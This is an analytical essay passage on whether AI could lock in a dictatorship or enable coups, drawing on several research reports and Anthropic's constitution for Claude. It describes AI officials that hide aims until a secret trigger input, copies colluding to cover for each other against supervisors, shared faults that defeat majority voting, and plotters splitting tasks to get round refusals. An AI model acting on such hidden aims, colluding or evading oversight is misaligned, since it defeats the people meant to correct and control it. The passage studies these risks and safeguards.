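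Computers could keep such a record intact for a very long time. If a machine stores several copies of each piece of data and uses the version that most copies share, random damage is harmless unless it affects more than half of them, and the chance of that falls exponentially as the number of copies rises. The same method protects long calculations, and the hardware needed to keep the risk of error constant grows only in proportion to log(*w*), where *w* is the number of steps. With copies on several continents, the record would also survive an earthquake or a bomb.

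A perfect record doesn't stop an AI system's aims from shifting as it learns about the world. To limit this, a government could frequently reset its AI officials to a tested version. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the stored system, tell them the facts in different orders and compare their answers. If a question kept producing disagreement, the government could forbid it. In the extreme case, it could halt progress in philosophy and technology altogether.

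### Officials that share those aims

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developer or owner intends, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably for very capable systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a ruler who wants lock-in has an easier problem than AI developers in general, and that enough time and money would probably solve it. He would only need AI of roughly human ability. He could use slow and expensive methods, because a dominant government can ban any rival AI. And the aims of his AI officials would only have to be close to his own, since his human successors would probably differ from him more.

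He could also test AI officials in ways that are impossible with people, such as putting thousands of copies through a simulated coup to see which side they took. But a system might behave well until it received a signal that its testers could not produce, such as the prime factors of a particular huge number, which are easy to check by multiplying them but too hard to work out for a test. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest supervising a system whenever it meets such an input, and examining its internal calculations for hidden aims.

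They consider their arguments about storage and dominance solid, and those about alignment and shifting aims less certain. They also argue only that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to create an institution they could not change later.

The argument that a dominant ruler would face an easier alignment problem is partly circular. A ruler who already dominates the world can spend decades testing his AI, but he may need powerful AI to become dominant, and while he is competing for it he has to use whatever works. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman offer two ways round this. Most of the world's powers might set up the institution by agreement, and AI built to enforce their compromise could make each side's promises more believable. A ruler could also start with a system stable enough to last a few decades and use that time to improve it. The first route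 needs more cooperation than states have ever managed. The second still leaves him relying on imperfect AI at the beginning, when he has the most rivals.

### How likely a lasting dictatorship is

The economist Bryan Caplan wrote about lasting dictatorship before most of the recent progress in AI. His chapter "The totalitarian threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), discusses totalitarian regimes, which try to control almost every part of people's lives. He points out that Soviet and Chinese communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that reform came later, when conditions were better. He thinks these regimes softened because power passed to leaders who were less willing to sacrifice lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that he lost control of.

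Caplan therefore doubts that better surveillance of the public would make such regimes last longer. The people who changed them were sceptics inside the party, and street cameras would not have identified them. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep sceptics out of office, and about drugs that would keep a leader alive. Sandberg estimates that ending ageing would add little time to the average dictator's rule, but Caplan is concerned with leaders as secure as Stalin and Mao.

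He also thinks officials lost faith because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it stops learning from other countries and falls behind them. A world government could escape this choice, since it would have no neighbours to envy or fear. A few totalitarian states that divided the world between them could largely escape it too, because their officials would see only similar poverty abroad and each state would have to keep up only with other stagnant ones. Caplan admits the evidence is thin, because the communist governments of eastern Europe fell together and he counts them as basically one case.

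He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world government at most a 20% chance, since 25% of 20% is already 5%.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a 2024 article by Stephen Clare for a careers charity, includes a rough estimate for the next century. Clare gives a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone will then attempt it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed:

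25% × 25% × 5% = 0.3%

If that risk stayed the same for ten centuries, it would add up to about 3%, close to Caplan's 5%. The agreement means little, because both men were guessing and Clare also considers a dictatorship that controls only one large country. Clare's result depends mostly on his own estimate of 5%, which he chose partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. Changing that estimate to 25% raises the risk per century to 1.6%.

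### Coups without many helpers

AI might also help people who are not yet in power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It describes three dangers. A head of state or a company could replace human staff with AI that obeys one leader. Someone could secretly train AI systems to serve him while they appear to serve everyone, then wait until the army was using them. Or a few people could have sole access to the AI that is best at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

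Past plotters needed many people to go along with them. Suppose a plotter needs 80 of an army's 100 units to obey him, and each unit has a 60% chance of doing so. If the units decide independently, his chance of success is less than 1 in 10,000. If copies of one AI system control all 100 units, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so his chance is about 60%. The AI gives him no such advantage if most soldiers would accept the order. If each unit has a 90% chance of obeying, he succeeds 99.9% of the time with independent human units and 90% with copies.

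Real soldiers watch which side seems to be winning, so their decisions aren't independent and the difference would be smaller than in this example. But the example shows why AI would help a plotter most with something many people would refuse to do.

### Whether the ruler could trust his AI

Replacing officials with AI gives a ruler a new principal–agent problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman themselves wrote in 2023 that people knew less about predicting and controlling advanced AI systems than about predicting and controlling other people. A king can guess that a governor wants money, rank and safety for his family, and can use these to reward or threaten him. If an AI official's training went wrong, the ruler might not know its goals or have any way to reward or threaten it.

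Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would have AI supervisors check the AI officials. Roman and Qing emperors also had officials report on each other, but this works only if the officials don't collude. If copies of one AI system had all developed the same unwanted aim, they would have a reason to cover for each other.

A ruler with plenty of time might find and correct such faults, but a plotter who acted soon would have to use AI that nobody yet knows how to align reliably.

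A reader commenting on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that someone using AI to seize power would have to trust it with weapons and secrets. He couldn't easily use people to keep it under control, because he would be trying to do without them. If the AI's aims differed from his, it would be well placed to take power for itself. If it handed power to him as instructed, that would be some evidence that alignment had worked.

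A ruler who relied on AI would also depend on whoever had trained it. Unless he was an engineer, he could not check for himself whether it was secretly loyal to someone else. He would have to trust his engineers, or use AI inspectors that the same engineers may have built. He might have far fewer people to fear than Stalin did, but each could do more damage.

### Many copies, one fault

One safeguard against an unreliable AI official is to ask several and follow the majority. If nine AI judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.09% of the time. If all nine share the same faults and so make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. In the middle column below, each judge is again wrong 10% of the time, but in 1% of cases a shared fault misleads all nine.

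| Number of judges | Majority wrong if mistakes are independent | If a tenth of mistakes are shared | If all mistakes are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 1.1% | 10% |

As more judges are added, even a small shared fault comes to cause most of the wrong verdicts. With nine judges it causes more than nine in ten of them, and adding more judges cannot bring the total error rate below 1%. Copies of one AI system have the same training, so they probably share many faults. When a shared fault makes all the judges wrong, there is also no disagreement to reveal the error.

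Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that voting removes only random errors. To deal with other errors, they rely on supervisors that have seen less of the potentially misleading material, and on finding the cause of any strange behaviour and redesigning the system. This works for faults that somebody notices. A ruler could also buy AI from several unrelated developers, whose systems would be less likely to fail in the same way, but he would depend on several companies, any of which might turn against him.

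### Rivals and subjects with AI

Other people will have AI too, just as Indian nationalists had the telegraph. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that one country, or a group of countries, might use a breakthrough in AI to subdue the rest. Caplan answered that modern communications would spread the breakthrough before anyone could use it that way. His reply is more convincing for ideas than for equipment, because a rival who learns how a system works still needs the chips and electricity to run many copies of it. A leader with more of both could stay ahead for some time.

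Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, worry that the spread of AI could make governments too weak. They build on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that freedom survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state that can crush society and one that cannot keep order. AGI could let a government watch people and predict their behaviour in much more detail. But it could also let companies and other private groups coordinate thousands of AI agents and outperform slow ministries, until people no longer saw much reason to obey the state.

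Governments may be slow to benefit even from AI that works. Bullock and colleagues mention a tax department whose software flagged firms as fraudulent. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted against them slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for doing so.

Access to AI might not be enough to protect a ruler's subjects, though. Bullock and colleagues cite an argument that factory work helped to bring about democracy because it made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If AGI did the factory work, a strike would do the ruler little harm, so his subjects could have less bargaining power even if they found it easier to organise.

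A dominant government could also afford to watch its subjects closely. According to *AGI and Lock-in*, renting eight computer chips that together probably matched a human brain in raw computing speed cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Assigning that much computing to each of 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, more than six times world output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. After ten years, the annual cost would be about equal to today's world output at the slow rate, or about 2% of it at the fast rate.

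Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that much surveillance would be unnecessary, because the government might only have to stop people from building powerful weapons, founding a rival institution or leaving for space. That is true if the government already dominates the world, but a dictator who rules one country among many also has to deal with foreign armies.

### What the ruler would still have to decide

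Even perfectly obedient AI officials would need to know what the ruler wanted. If they made a million decisions a day and referred one in a thousand to him, he would face a thousand questions a day. Philip II struggled with about forty petitions a day. To send the ruler only forty questions, the AI officials would have to settle all but one in 25,000 decisions themselves. They could summarise the questions and predict his answers, but he would have time to check very few of these predictions, and copies of one system might all misread him in the same way.

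Sometimes a ruler would not yet have decided what he wanted, so an AI official could not work it out from his orders. Stalin, for example, avoided final plans because he wanted to be free to change his mind. Telling several copies of the AI the facts in different orders would help to show where a ruler's wishes were unclear. If their answers depended on the order, his stated aims did not settle the question. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a central interpreter could then choose one answer for every official to follow.

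This would stop the officials from quarrelling, even if the answer was not the one the ruler would have given. After his death, nobody could correct it. A government of this kind might therefore last a very long time while moving further from what its founder wanted.

### Keeping many people involved

Several proposed safeguards are meant to stop anyone from taking or keeping power without the cooperation of many others. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and to let outsiders inspect those systems for secret loyalties. They also want several groups to have access to the most capable AI, so that each can keep the others in check. 80,000 Hours suggests designing autonomous weapons so that one person cannot control a large army.

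One way to do that would be to have the weapons work only if enough officials approve. Suppose a plotter has a 30% chance of persuading each of seven officials to approve an illegal order, and each official would approve a lawful order 90% of the time.

| Approval needed | Illegal order goes through | Lawful order goes through |
|---|---|---|
| One official alone | 30% | 90% |
| Any 5 of the 7 | 2.9% | 97% |
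| All 7 | 0.02% | 48% |

Requiring five of the seven officials to approve an order blocks more illegal orders than relying on one official, and also lets more lawful ones through. Requiring all seven to approve blocks almost every illegal order but also half of the lawful ones, much as the liberum veto paralysed the Polish parliament. These figures assume that the officials decide independently. A leader who appoints all seven, or who can remove them one at a time as Stalin did with his colleagues, could get illegal orders approved much more easily.

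Anthropic relies partly on its AI model, Claude, to help prevent illegitimate seizures of power. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic says that people seizing power this way used to need the help of many soldiers, officials and citizens, and that AI could remove this check. It therefore wants Claude to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic asks. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process such as an election, remains accountable to courts and a free press, and is acting openly. The constitution also forbids Claude ever to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy.

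Such a refusal could be powerful because every copy of the model would refuse. But a plotter who found a way around it could use the same method on every copy. He might also divide his plan into tasks that each looked harmless, just as Stalin's appointments had.

The rule also binds only those who choose to keep it. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. A government could build a model without any such rule, or steal one and retrain it. If someone gained control of Claude illegitimately, the constitution directs Claude to stop helping them, without sabotaging their work or resisting retraining. Anthropic accepts this limit because it cannot yet be sure that an AI system's judgement is sound, and a system willing to fight its owners over a mistaken belief could be as dangerous as a coup.

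Outside enforcement could make these rules harder to evade. Clare suggests that countries might set up shared institutions to monitor advanced AI, perhaps with a way of shutting it down remotely. But he warns that a dictator might capture such an institution, and Caplan thinks that uniting the world against the dangers of AI could be more dangerous than leaving the world divided. Caplan would rather keep many independent countries, so that people under one government can see how others live. But independent countries competing to build the most capable AI have less time to find out whether it will obey them.
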